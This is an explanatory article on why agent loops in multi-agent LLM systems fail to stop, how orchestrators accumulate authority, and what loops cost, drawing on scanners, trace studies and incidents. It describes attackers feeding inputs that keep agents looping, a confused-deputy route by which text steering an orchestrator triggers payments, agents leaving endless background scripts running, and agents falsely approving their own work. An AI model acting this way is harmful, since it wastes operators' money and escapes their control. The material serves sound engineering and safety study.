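# Runaway loops and over-powerful orchestrators in multi-agent LLM systems

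## What is an orchestrator, and what tells an agent loop to stop?

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several AI agents, each built on a large language model (LLM), work on a task and affect one another's behaviour. In one common design, a central agent called the orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents, collects their results and usually decides when the work is done. Two weaknesses recur in these systems. The agents work in loops that may have nothing to reliably end them, and the orchestrator may end up with more permissions, influence and information than its task needs.

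In mid-2026 the design was most visible in programming tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They found that organisations rarely set out to connect their agents to one another, but that commercial coding agents start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

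### One agent and its loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It needs ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, to open a file or search the web. Reid and colleagues use the word "agent" only for a model and harness that together repeat a cycle of planning how to make progress, acting through a tool, and observing the result. They use "planning" for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they make no claim about what goes on inside the model.

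Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the mechanics for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the files in this folder". The model cannot carry out that request. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Reduced to its skeleton, the loop looks like this:

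```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's task
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply to the user
    results = harness runs the requested tools
    add results to context
```

The context is all the text the model receives at one step, and it grows with every pass. Codex resends the whole history each time, so the total text it sends rises roughly with the square of the conversation's length. A model's context window is the most text it can take in one call. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

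Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A user asks the model to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first turn, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they all pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in one sentence and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

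### Loops inside loops

An agent can act as an orchestrator when one of its tools starts other agents, called its workers. Each worker runs the same loop as before, with its own context. The orchestrator uses a worker much like a slow tool, sending it a task description and getting text back. In Anthropic's toolkit, that text is only the worker's final response, so the orchestrator never receives the steps behind it.

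Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working system in which a lead agent analyses the user's question, saves a plan and creates workers to research different aspects of the question. Each worker searches, evaluates the results and searches again before eventually reporting back. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether more research is needed. If so, it can create more workers or change its strategy. Otherwise the system leaves the research loop and passes the findings to a separate agent that adds citations.

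Each worker in that system runs its own loop, and the orchestrator runs another, assigning work and collecting results in rounds. Developers often wrap a further loop around both, which retries after an error or sends the result back when a reviewer rejects it. The limits on these loops multiply, so small limits can still allow many model calls. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the computation used by a centralized system as the number of orchestrator rounds, times the number of workers, times the steps each worker may take. Five rounds with four workers and ten steps each allow 200 model calls by the workers alone. If an outer loop permits three attempts at the whole task, the workers can make up to 600.

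When a worker finishes, it ends only its own loop. Its report is added as text to the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator may respond by starting a new worker on the same question.

In the central, hub-and-spoke arrangement, workers exchange messages with the orchestrator and not with each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this a single point of control in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They also note that workers generally cannot see the full task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly or picks the wrong worker, all the work that follows suffers.

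Three other arrangements help to show what the hub adds.

- Independent agents each work on the task in isolation, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them. An orchestrator can check one answer against another and send a worker back, whereas here no agent has that role.
- In peer-to-peer exchange every agent can message every other, and in the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the agents debate in rounds to reach a consensus. Steering and stopping are then matters for the group, or for a preset number of rounds, and not for one agent.
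- A fixed pipeline sends work along a path that a programmer wrote in advance, which Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts with agents that direct their own process. An orchestrator picks the next step while the task is under way; a simple pipeline ends when its last step has run.

Real systems mix these designs. A hybrid keeps the orchestrator but lets workers exchange some messages directly, and a hierarchy puts further coordinating agents between the top and the bottom. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also describes a shared message pool, where agents read and write at different times, as in MetaGPT. Its example of the purely central design is Magentic-One, in which one agent collects the intermediate results and directs all the others. Kim and colleagues found that the best arrangement depends on the task.

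### How a loop learns that it is finished

An agent loop needs a signal to stop. The signal can come from the model's judgement that the task is complete, from the mere absence of another tool request, or from something outside the model.

The usual starting point is to let the model judge when to stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, describes an ordinary session as one that stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. The lead agent of the research system similarly judges whether the whole investigation has found enough to answer the question.

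The harness, though, can only check whether the latest reply contains a tool call, as the fifth line of the pseudocode does. It cannot inspect the model's judgement that the work is finished. The check usually matches that judgement, because a model that has finished has no reason to call another tool, but the two can differ. Bolin notes that the closing message may be a question to the user instead of an answer, and the harness hands back control either way. A single reply can also contain both text and tool calls, so a model could announce that the work is done while requesting another search, and the loop would continue.

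Outside signals to stop come from tests, limits and people. In Claude Code, a user can state a goal, and each time the working model tries to stop, a separate evaluator model checks whether the goal is met. If it isn't, the working model continues until it is or until it reaches a maximum number of turns. Anthropic's example is to raise a web page's score on Lighthouse, an automated quality test, to at least 90, and to give up after five tries. The score is a good criterion because a program computes it. The evaluator's judgment is a weaker signal because the evaluator is itself a language model and can misread what it sees. Some recurring loops, such as one that checks a code submission every five minutes, run until the work is complete or a person cancels them.

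The simplest way to stop a loop is a hard bound, which is a cap on turns, time, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) or money that code enforces regardless of what the model outputs. Anthropic's toolkit offers caps on turns and spending. Without either, the loop runs until the model finishes by itself. According to the documentation, this is fine for a well-defined task, but a request such as "improve this codebase" is likely to run long. When a cap ends a run, the harness returns an error status instead of a result, so the program that started the agent can distinguish a run that hit a cap from one that finished.

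The model's judgement and the absence of a tool call share a weakness because both are outputs of the same model, which reads text from strangers. A web page, a customer's support ticket or another agent's report enters the context alongside the developer's instructions. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight it deserves, but every item still feeds into the next reply, which determines whether the loop continues. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who cannot touch an agent's code and can only submit ordinary inputs such as documents, links or tickets. Such an attacker may still be able to make the agent repeat tool calls, retries or calls to other agents. If no effective bound covers the repeated path, the result is what they call an infinite agentic loop. An unclear error message from a tool can have the same effect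 without an attacker.

A turn counter does not have this problem, because it advances by one on every pass regardless of what the web page contains. But it carries no information about the task, so it will stop a run that is one step from success just as it stops one that is making no progress.

A loop stops correctly when further work would add nothing that matters, as in the example of the repaired tests. It can stop correctly even when it hasn't succeeded. If a user asks for a document that does not exist, the agent should stop and report that the search found nothing.

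An agent loop can end before the necessary work is done because the model stops at a result that is merely good enough, which is the problem Anthropic's evaluator addresses. An outside limit can also end the loop too early. In the example of the failing tests, a cap of two turns would have ended the run before the model edited anything.

An agent loop stops late when it keeps running after the useful work is done. While developing its research system, Anthropic saw agents continue when they already had enough results, and early versions started as many as 50 workers for simple queries. This waste is expensive because the company's multi-agent systems already use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

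In the fourth outcome, nothing in the loop's own logic would ever end it, so it runs until money or computing capacity runs out or someone loses patience. The same early agents sometimes searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. While a run is still going, an observer may be unable to tell whether it will stop late, will never stop, or is making slow but real progress. This makes a limit hard to choose, because tightening it reduces waste but also cuts off more good work.

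### What an orchestrator accumulates

An orchestrator's reach can grow in three respects, which are easy to run together because they often grow at the same time.

Permissions are the actions that the surrounding software will carry out for an agent, such as reading a folder, sending an email or paying an invoice. They are set outside the model. In Anthropic's toolkit, for instance, a developer can block a tool by name. If the model requests it anyway, the harness returns a rejection message instead of running the tool.

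Decision power is control over what happens to the work of others. In Kim and colleagues' formal model, the orchestrator decides how to combine the workers' outputs, whether it can override them, whether memory persists between rounds, and under what conditions the process terminates. It doesn't need permission to access files or accounts to make these decisions.

The orchestrator's context, meaning the information it can see, includes the original request, its own plan and every worker's report, while each worker may see only its own assignment. Short reports slow the growth of the orchestrator's context, but they also mean that it directs the work from summaries.

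An orchestrator can have few permissions but a great deal of decision power. For example, it may have no access to a company's payment system but be able to instruct a worker that does. If the worker treats every instruction from the orchestrator as authorised, the orchestrator can in practice make payments, and so can anyone whose text steers the orchestrator. In computer security, a program like this worker is called a confused deputy, because it has legitimate permissions and someone without them gets it to use them. Reid and colleagues consider LLM agents especially prone to this, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. Removing a permission from the orchestrator therefore does little if it can still direct a worker that has the same permission.

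The problems of runaway loops and orchestrator authority overlap when the orchestrator decides whether to stop. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent assigns the searches, reads the reports, judges whether they suffice and can create more workers if they do not. This division of labour is sensible because no other agent has enough information to make that judgement. However, a mistaken or manipulated orchestrator can keep the work going, and each extra round uses its workers' tools and permissions again.

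## Why can an agent loop run without end?

An agent loop can run without end when its continuation depends on what a model, a tool or another agent returns, and no counter, clock or budget stops it regardless of what comes back. Hou and colleagues, who searched thousands of published agent programs for such loops in July 2026, define the failure by three conditions. First, the program has a feedback path, meaning that the result of one step leads back to an earlier step. Second, something on that path either costs money, such as a model call, or makes the stored state grow, such as a message added to the history, which makes every later call longer. Third, no effective bound covers the path.

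All three parts have to be present. A program that checks a local folder for new files until someone switches it off has a feedback path and no bound, but each check uses almost no resources and has no lasting effect.

The word "infinite" describes the program, not any particular run. A loop that meets the definition may end after two passes every time it runs, because the model happens to stop requesting tools. It still counts as a failure because nothing in the code guarantees that the loop will end.

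### A web search with no last pass

Hou and colleagues' main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project that can call models from several providers. For models from Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, Bisheng uses a short function with a loop in it.

The function starts by setting `finish_reason` to an empty value, and the next line opens a loop that repeats as long as `finish_reason` is empty or equals "tool_calls". The first pass therefore always runs. Moonshot's service returns a finish reason with every reply, which is "tool_calls" if the model has requested a tool and "stop" if it has given its answer.

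Inside the loop, the function sends the message history to the model and stores the reply and its finish reason. It then goes through the tool calls in the reply. For a web search, it adds the model's message and a tool message containing the search arguments to the history. Moonshot's service runs the search itself, so the caller only has to return the arguments. The stored finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the loop repeats and sends the longer history to the model.

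The loop can end only through the condition at the top, which depends on the model's output. The function has no timeout and no limit on passes or tool calls. Its `break` statement runs when the model requests a tool other than web search, but it exits only the inner loop over the tool calls. The outer loop's condition still holds, so the function sends the same history again, with no error message to indicate that the tool is unavailable.

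The sample code in Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API's Internet Search Functionality* has the same uncapped condition, although it does return an error for an unknown tool. The Python sample limits each reply to 32,768 tokens but doesn't limit the number of replies. Using a loop is sensible because, according to Moonshot's *Use Kimi API to Complete Tool Calls*, the model usually searches first and then fetches the pages it has found, so a single pass often wouldn't be enough.

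In the sample run that Moonshot prints, one search adds 13,046 tokens to the prompt. About 76 searches of that size would fill the one-million-token context window of the model the company recommends. The service would then presumably reject the next request, which would end the loop with an error, but only after a great deal of spending. If the harness shortens a long history, as Codex does, the window would not fill and the loop could continue. Bisheng's repeated request for an unavailable tool would never fill the window either, because the history does not grow in that case.

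### What feeds the loop

Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 failures and sorted them into six patterns. The most common, with 17 cases, is a retry without a limit. In LiteRAG, an open-source project, the planner asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and calls the model again. If parsing succeeds but a later check rejects the plan, the code resets its success marker to false, which also leads to another call. Retrying makes sense when the cause is temporary, such as a dropped connection, but if the model keeps producing a format that the parser cannot read, the next attempt is likely to fail for the same reason.

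Tool-call iteration accounts for 16 cases. In the basic form, as in the Bisheng function, each tool request leads to another model call. An NVIDIA sample virtual assistant has a variant in which the code retries if the model returns neither a tool call nor usable text. It adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the history and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

*Build a Customer Support Bot*, a tutorial from LangChain, the company behind the agent libraries LangChain and LangGraph, contains nearly the same loop, including the same sentence. The shared wording suggests a common origin but does not prove one. The omission could spread when a tutorial writer leaves out the cap to keep the code short and developers paste the example into a product. Hou and colleagues excluded tutorials from their search, so they would have counted the copies but not the originals.

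A further 14 cases, in 13 projects, are conversations between agents with no limit on turns. In AutoGen, a library for building agent conversations, a developer can set a maximum number of turns or write a test that recognises a closing message. If the developer relies only on the test and no agent sends a closing message, each reply prompts another.

Nine cases are cycles in a workflow. LangGraph lets developers describe an agent's work as a graph, with steps as nodes and the permitted moves between them as edges. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives a minimal example, with one edge from step a to step b and another from b back to a. These edges create a loop even though the developer never writes a loop statement. In real applications the edge back is often conditional, and the condition may depend on model output, such as whether the latest reply contains a tool call.

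Seven cases are message re-entry. Hou and colleagues give no worked example, but the term suggests that a message the system produced returns as new input and starts another round. All seven come from two projects, so they are weak evidence that the pattern is common.

The last five cases involve a nested agent run, delegation from one agent to another, or feedback from an evaluator. This pattern is the closest to an orchestrator's ordinary work. *The Perils of Infinite Loops in a Multi-Agent System*, a user's account in LlamaIndex's community forum, describes a loop that began with a simple arithmetic request. The user had one agent for addition and another for multiplication. When asked to "Multiply the last answer by 2", the system transferred the task to an agent, which requested another transfer, and the transfers continued without end. This is a single anecdote, and nobody in the thread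 established the cause.

At least 33 of the 68 cases, the retries and the tool-call loops, can occur with only one agent. In a multi-agent system, every worker can have these faults, and loops can also form in the conversations and handovers between agents.

The study also records causes, and a case can have more than one. In 26 cases the model's output controlled termination, and in 23 the path had no exit. The reviewers confirmed a case only if it lacked a strong bound, so all 68 lacked one.

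### Why an inner limit may not cover an outer loop

Many of these programs use libraries that offer a limit, but whether setting one solves the problem depends on which loop it applies to. A developer who has set a limit may reasonably believe the problem is solved when it isn't.

Suppose a worker may take at most ten turns per run, and an evaluator restarts it whenever the result is not good enough. Each run starts a new count, so after 50 rejections the worker may have taken 500 turns without exceeding its limit. Hou and colleagues count the inner cap as covering the outer cycle only if it also constrains the outer path, as a single allowance of turns shared by all the worker's runs would. Kim and colleagues' formula gives the same result because it multiplies rounds, workers and steps, so the total has no maximum if any one of them is unlimited.

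OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's agent toolkit, describes a limit on the number of turns within a run. Exceeding the limit raises an error, but a program can catch that error and try again. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a user doing this once to try to recover the lost output and getting the same error. A single retry is harmless, but if the code retried until it succeeded, the limit would only pause the agent instead of stopping it.

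A counter can also restart without any such code. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, if a user's message is still waiting when a run in the company's toolkit reaches its turn limit, the message starts a new turn and the count starts over.

An outer limit can also miss an inner loop. According to a reply in the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, LangGraph's limit counts supersteps. A superstep is one round of running the graph's nodes. The loop in LangChain's tutorial, which retries after an empty reply, runs inside a single node. The graph stays on the same superstep until that node finishes, so the counter should not increase however many times the loop repeats.

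### How a program can search for such loops

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for these loops by static analysis, which means it reads source code without running it.

IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common representation, because the code for the same operation differs between libraries. A call to an agent may appear as `AgentExecutor.invoke()` in one library and `Runner.run()` in another. IAL-Scan supports eight libraries and turns both calls into the same kind of record. Other records describe what controls a loop, what adds to the stored state, where the program can exit, and which limits exist.

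It builds a dependence graph from these records. The nodes are loop controllers, costly actions, growing state and the parts of the program that contain them. The edges show how one can lead to another, including through implicit steps in the library, such as passing a tool request to its handler function. In the Bisheng graph, an edge runs from the end of the loop back to its start, and the model call and the growing history lie on the path between them.

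IAL-Scan then searches the graph for cycles, meaning groups of nodes that can all reach one another. It ignores exits at this stage because an exit shows only that the program might leave the cycle. For each cycle that can reach a costly or state-growing action, it identifies what decides whether the cycle continues and checks whether a limit covers the whole repeated path. It records Bisheng's exit but does not count it as a limit, because the exit depends on model output.

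A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, then discards candidates that look harmless, and people review the rest. Across 6,549 public Python repositories, the static search produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. The model reduced these to 74 alerts, and the reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In each of the six false alarms, the loop was real but had an effective limit that the tool missed, such as a library's default maximum of three iterations.

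When Hou and colleagues switched off the knowledge of libraries, alerts rose from 74 to 276, while the confirmed failures among them fell to 61. The model's filtering is less consistent. It kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same 340 candidates.

The researchers also gave the 264 projects to a general coding agent, Codex, with the same underlying model and a limit of three minutes per project. It raised 140 alerts and found 50 of the 68 failures. It hit the time or error limit in 75 projects and used about 34 times as many tokens per project as IAL-Scan.

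This comparison favours the scanner because all 68 failures came from the scanner's own list. To look for failures it had missed, the reviewers checked the places that only Codex or a simpler model-based check had flagged, and found seven more. Even if Codex found all seven, only about four in ten of its alerts were correct. Codex might have found more with more time per project, so the result is better evidence about cost and false alarms than about how much a coding agent could find.

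### What the scanner cannot find

IAL-Scan checks for loops that lack a bound. By design, it does not flag loops that are bounded but do nothing useful. If an agent capped at 200 turns searched 200 times for a document that does not exist, the scanner would still pass it, because the cap bounds that path.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a paper on analysing agent failures, calls this kind of repetition a step loop. Under its definition, an agent is in a step loop when the record of its run contains two consecutive groups of steps and the later group repeats the earlier one in purpose, action and outcome, with no observable progress. A person or a model has to judge whether two differently worded searches are equivalent, and this cannot be determined in advance from the source code.

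*RADAgent* (2026) reports a real case from a system that automates DNA-sequencing analyses. The system's open-weight model tended to repeat a tool call when it should have finished. The harness detected this 14 times in six sessions and inserted a reminder to summarise, which ended the loop 12 times. The other two loops continued until they reached the cap on calls. Because of the cap, none of these loops would meet Hou and colleagues' definition, but they all wasted work.

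The study also does not measure how common infinite agentic loops are. The 47 affected projects are about 0.7% of the repositories, but the share among agents in use could be higher or lower. The researchers looked for missed failures only in the 264 projects that the scanner had already flagged, so the number it missed in the other 6,285 is unknown. The sample excludes closed commercial systems, languages other than Python and libraries beyond the eight. On the other hand, a repository needed only one GitHub star to qualify, so some of the affected projects may have hardly any users. The study identifies code paths that could run away and does not count actual runaway runs. It lists exhausted API budgets as a possible effect of 65 of the 68 failures, based on reading the code rather than on billing records.

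### Why no detector can be perfect

Better engineering could reduce these errors but not remove them all. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. An agent's harness is a program, and its tools can run other programs, so a perfect detector of endless agent loops would have to solve the halting problem. The proof does not rule out a detector that makes mistakes or sometimes gives no answer. For example, a checker could approve a loop only if it finds a counter that rises on every pass and a fixed value at which the loop ends. Every loop it approves will stop if each pass does, but it will also reject some harmless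 loops. A harness that enforces a cap while the agent runs does not need to predict whether the loop will stop.

### How the cost grows

The resent history makes a long run far more expensive than its number of turns suggests. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens, and ignore the standing instructions. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 2,000 × *n* on turn *n*. The total over *n* turns is

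2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

This gives 420,000 tokens for 20 turns and 40.2 million for 200. The model reads almost 96 times as many tokens in a run ten times as long. Later turns use more tokens, so the last 59 of the 200 turns account for about as many as the first 141.

Whether 2,000 tokens per turn is realistic depends on the tools. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, analysed 600 published runs of coding agents and found that the median tool result had only 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness. Moonshot's single web search added more than 13,000 tokens. The total is proportional to the tokens added per turn, so 200 turns at 300 tokens each would still mean reading about 6 million tokens.

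Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. When a prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses the earlier computation and charges less for that part, roughly a tenth of the standard price according to *Silent and Costly* (2026). Agents benefit from this because each prompt repeats the last one and adds a little at the end. In Kumar and Pandey's simulation of near-ideal caching, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, and a calculation that ignored caching overstated the cost about sevenfold.

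Caching leaves the shape of the curve as it was. If every turn's 2,000 new tokens cost the full price and all the older ones cost a tenth, the input costs as much as the following numbers of full-price tokens:

| Turns | Tokens the model reads | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420,000 | 78,000 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | 1.19 million |
| 200 | 40.2 million | 4.38 million |

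With caching, the 200-turn run costs about a ninth of what it would without, but still 56 times as much as the 20-turn run. Savings can be smaller in practice. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured cost reductions of 41% to 80% across three providers in more than 500 web research sessions.

Kumar and Pandey's data also suggest that the number of turns is the main driver of cost. Turn count explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the average size of tool results explained 4%. Part of this relationship follows from how cost is calculated, and they do not show that an agent could skip turns and still succeed. That caveat matters less for a runaway loop, because the extra turns contribute nothing.

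If the harness keeps the history within a fixed length, each turn costs at most a fixed amount, so the total cost grows only in proportion to the number of turns. The total cost is still unlimited if the loop can run for any number of turns.

Dividing the work among agents has a similar effect, because each worker starts with a short context. Under the same assumptions, four workers that take 50 turns each read a total of 10.2 million tokens, about a quarter of what one agent reads in 200 turns. The orchestrator's own reading adds to that total, and the saving disappears if the orchestrator keeps starting new workers.

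## What has happened when agents did not stop?

Hou and colleagues' survey of code does not establish how often agents actually keep going or what happens when they do. Recorded runs can provide part of the answer, because they show how common a fault was in particular systems and whether the runs with that fault also failed. Incident reports show how bad the damage can get, but not how often it occurs, because nobody counts the agents that ran without trouble over the same period. Experiments in which researchers try to keep an agent going show that it can happen and what makes it easier, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens unprovoked.

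### Recorded runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection of traces, with 1,642 from seven open-source multi-agent frameworks. A trace is a record of an agent system's messages, tool calls and results, in order. The systems failed at 41% to 87% of their programming, mathematics and general assistance tasks, depending on the framework and the test.

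Six experts first read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted what went wrong without a prepared list of faults. The researchers used these notes to build MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their final agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A further round of human labelling, on two systems not used to build the taxonomy, gave 0.79.

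OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the full collection, using the definitions and some human-labelled examples. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77. The experts had not marked about one in six of the faults it reported, and it missed a little under a quarter of the faults they had marked.

Three of the 14 kinds of failure concern stopping. Needlessly repeating completed steps made up 15.7% of the failures, failing to recognise that the conditions for ending had been met made up 12.4%, and stopping too early made up 6.2%.

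These 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the faults, not of the runs. A run can contain several faults, and the proportion of runs with repeated steps may be much higher or lower than 15.7%.

Cemri and colleagues give counts by run for two frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, each tested with two open-weight models. ChatDev simulates a software company in which two agents at a time discuss each sub-task, and MetaGPT passes work along an assembly line of specialised roles. Each combination of framework and model ran 100 times on the same set of programming tasks.

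| Runs out of 100 with this fault | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Failure to recognise completion | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |

With the Qwen model, ChatDev almost always kept running after the work was done and almost never quit early, while MetaGPT quit early in nearly half its runs and rarely ran too long. A plausible reason is that a ChatDev sub-task ends only when one of the two agents writes a closing marker, so the conversation can continue long after the work is done. MetaGPT's assembly line has fewer open-ended conversations, but it can pass on unfinished work. CodeLlama, a much weaker model with 7 billion parameters, ran too long in both frameworks.

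The collection provides limited evidence about orchestrators because only two of its seven systems, Magentic-One and a system built on the AppWorld benchmark, have one agent at the hub. These two supply 225 of the 1,642 traces, about 14%. In the AppWorld system, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as email or a music player. The system often stopped too early, and Cemri and colleagues suggest that the hub design and the lack of a preset workflow made it harder to recognise when a task was finished.

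Poor communication with the supervisor can also cause repetition, even if no agent misjudges whether the task is complete. In one AppWorld trace, an agent that operated a phone service had information about the required username format but did not pass it on. The supervisor did not ask for it, and the system repeatedly failed to log in until the task failed.

### Is repetition a sign of failure?

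It would be natural to treat repeated steps as a warning that a run is going wrong. The evidence for that is weak.

Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs without telling the labelling model which were which. In ChatDev, repetition occurred in 20% of the runs in each group. In MetaGPT, it occurred in 17% of the successful runs and 22% of the failed ones. These runs appear to have used GPT-4o. With Qwen, ChatDev's rate was 96%, so the choice of model also matters a great deal.

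Failure to recognise that a task is complete looks more serious, because it appeared only in failed runs. Cemri and colleagues count it among the faults most likely to make a task fail. Their percentages are consistent with samples of only 30 runs per framework, which would mean the fault occurred in 4 of 38 failed runs and none of 22 successful ones. If the fault were unrelated to success, all four cases would still fall among the failed runs about 15% of the time. The finding is therefore plausible but weakly supported.

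Newer models repeat themselves as well. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied the same taxonomy to single agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. Agents using Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Incorrect verification, where an agent wrongly approves its own result, was a much better sign of failure. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

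Jha and colleagues conclude that some repetition may be a natural part of exploration. An investigator might sensibly return to the same log after learning something new. But when they examined repeated tool calls, they found no evidence that agents reread data productively. Most of the repeated calls were failed calls that the agent retried without correcting the mistake.

The two observations are compatible if much of the repetition is wasteful but doesn't prevent a capable model from succeeding. Repetition would then cost money but be a poor predictor of failure, and on its own it would be a bad reason to end a run. A rule that stopped Gemini 3 Flash at the first repeated step would have interrupted 71% of its successful runs.

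Jha and colleagues also chart how common each MAST category is. The chart repeats the percentages from Cemri and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm them.

The original percentages are now dated, because most of the traces come from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. About a quarter come from the two small open-weight models in the table. Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models would not be enough to remove these failures, because many arise from how a system divides and checks its work. The gap between ChatDev and MetaGPT when both use the same model supports their view that design matters, but it doesn't show how much a 2026 model would reduce the failures in either framework.

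### Two expensive loops

Outside the laboratory, the evidence consists of a few stories, some involving very large bills. In one, a company's accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls, or requests to other software services, in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. The loop also disrupted ongoing business transactions. The case appears in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an article on a risk report by the security company Mandiant, as an example of the harm weak controls can cause without an attacker.

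The figures imply more than four calls per second at roughly $3.30 each. An agent that waits for a model's reply before each new request would struggle to keep up that pace. The agent may have sent many requests in parallel, or one model reply may have set off a batch. Help Net Security does not describe the fault in the loop, so the case is much better evidence about speed and cost than about causes. At that speed, someone who checked the account hourly could have missed the entire episode.

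*AI makes mistakes, too* (2026), by Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, describes the second loop, which was slower. Albergotti had used OpenAI's Codex for months at little cost and had set no limit on automatic purchases of $5 in credit. After a software glitch erased the Codex chats, Albergotti reinstalled the program and asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent then reviewed the same data over and over on a computer at home while Albergotti travelled in Europe with a poor connection. OpenAI charged the account more than 20 times on some days, for a total of just under $500, and gave no refund.

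Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken the project's prompt too literally. Albergotti adds that Codex had also written that prompt. A model generates its account of an earlier run afterwards, and that account may not reflect what caused the loop. The missing spending limit is better established.

A bill of that size consists of about a hundred small charges, none of which would look alarming alone. Companies have a similar problem. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, argues that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance departments rarely review how agents work. SC Media, a trade publication that reported on Singh's work, says the difficulty is deciding whose job it is to notice the charges.

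Each account describes a single agent, so they show what an unlimited loop can cost, but not that adding agents raises the cost. The multi-agent cases that occurred outside experiments are less dramatic. The LlamaIndex user with the arithmetic agents reported no bill, and Anthropic caught the surplus workers in its research system during development. An orchestrator with many workers could plausibly spend money faster than the accounting agent did, but these incidents don't demonstrate that.

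Published accounts don't show how often runaway loops happen. Large bills get attention, but a company that catches a loop after spending three dollars has little reason to write about it. Some companies may also prefer to keep a large loss quiet. These accounts could therefore make runaway loops look either more or less common than they are.

### Agents that answer each other

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a more controlled study of agents in a realistic setting. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine and could use email, run commands and post on Discord. The agents in the loop experiments used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

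OpenClaw, the software that runs the agents, includes a scheduler that can wake an agent every half hour or start a task at a set time (a cron job). The scheduler is therefore another outer loop that a limit on turns per run does not cover.

Agents sometimes repeated actions without anyone provoking them. One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and the agent kept replying to messages it had already answered because the owner hadn't specified when a message was dealt with. The owner first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail.

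Two agents were replying to each other on Discord when their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to continue. After this false alarm, the researchers tried four ways of producing a real loop.

An agent called Ash was first asked to check for recently changed files until there were none. Ash found one, checked less and less often for about three minutes, and then correctly stopped.

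Next, they asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file, so that each check would create a new change. Ash wrote two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. The agent itself did not loop, but both scripts would run forever. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. It still left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

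In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes on their projects. Flux misread its own earlier messages as coming from a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash identified the mistake in its messages but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux recovered and ended the conversation.

Finally, the researchers told both agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. A loop was almost guaranteed, since every reply asked for another. According to an early version of the report, the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, figures that TechCentral.ie repeated. The revised version gives a duration of about one hour, on 8 February, after which the agents cancelled their own scheduled relay jobs. This episode is easy to confuse with the earlier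 false alarm, in which a person kept prompting the agents.

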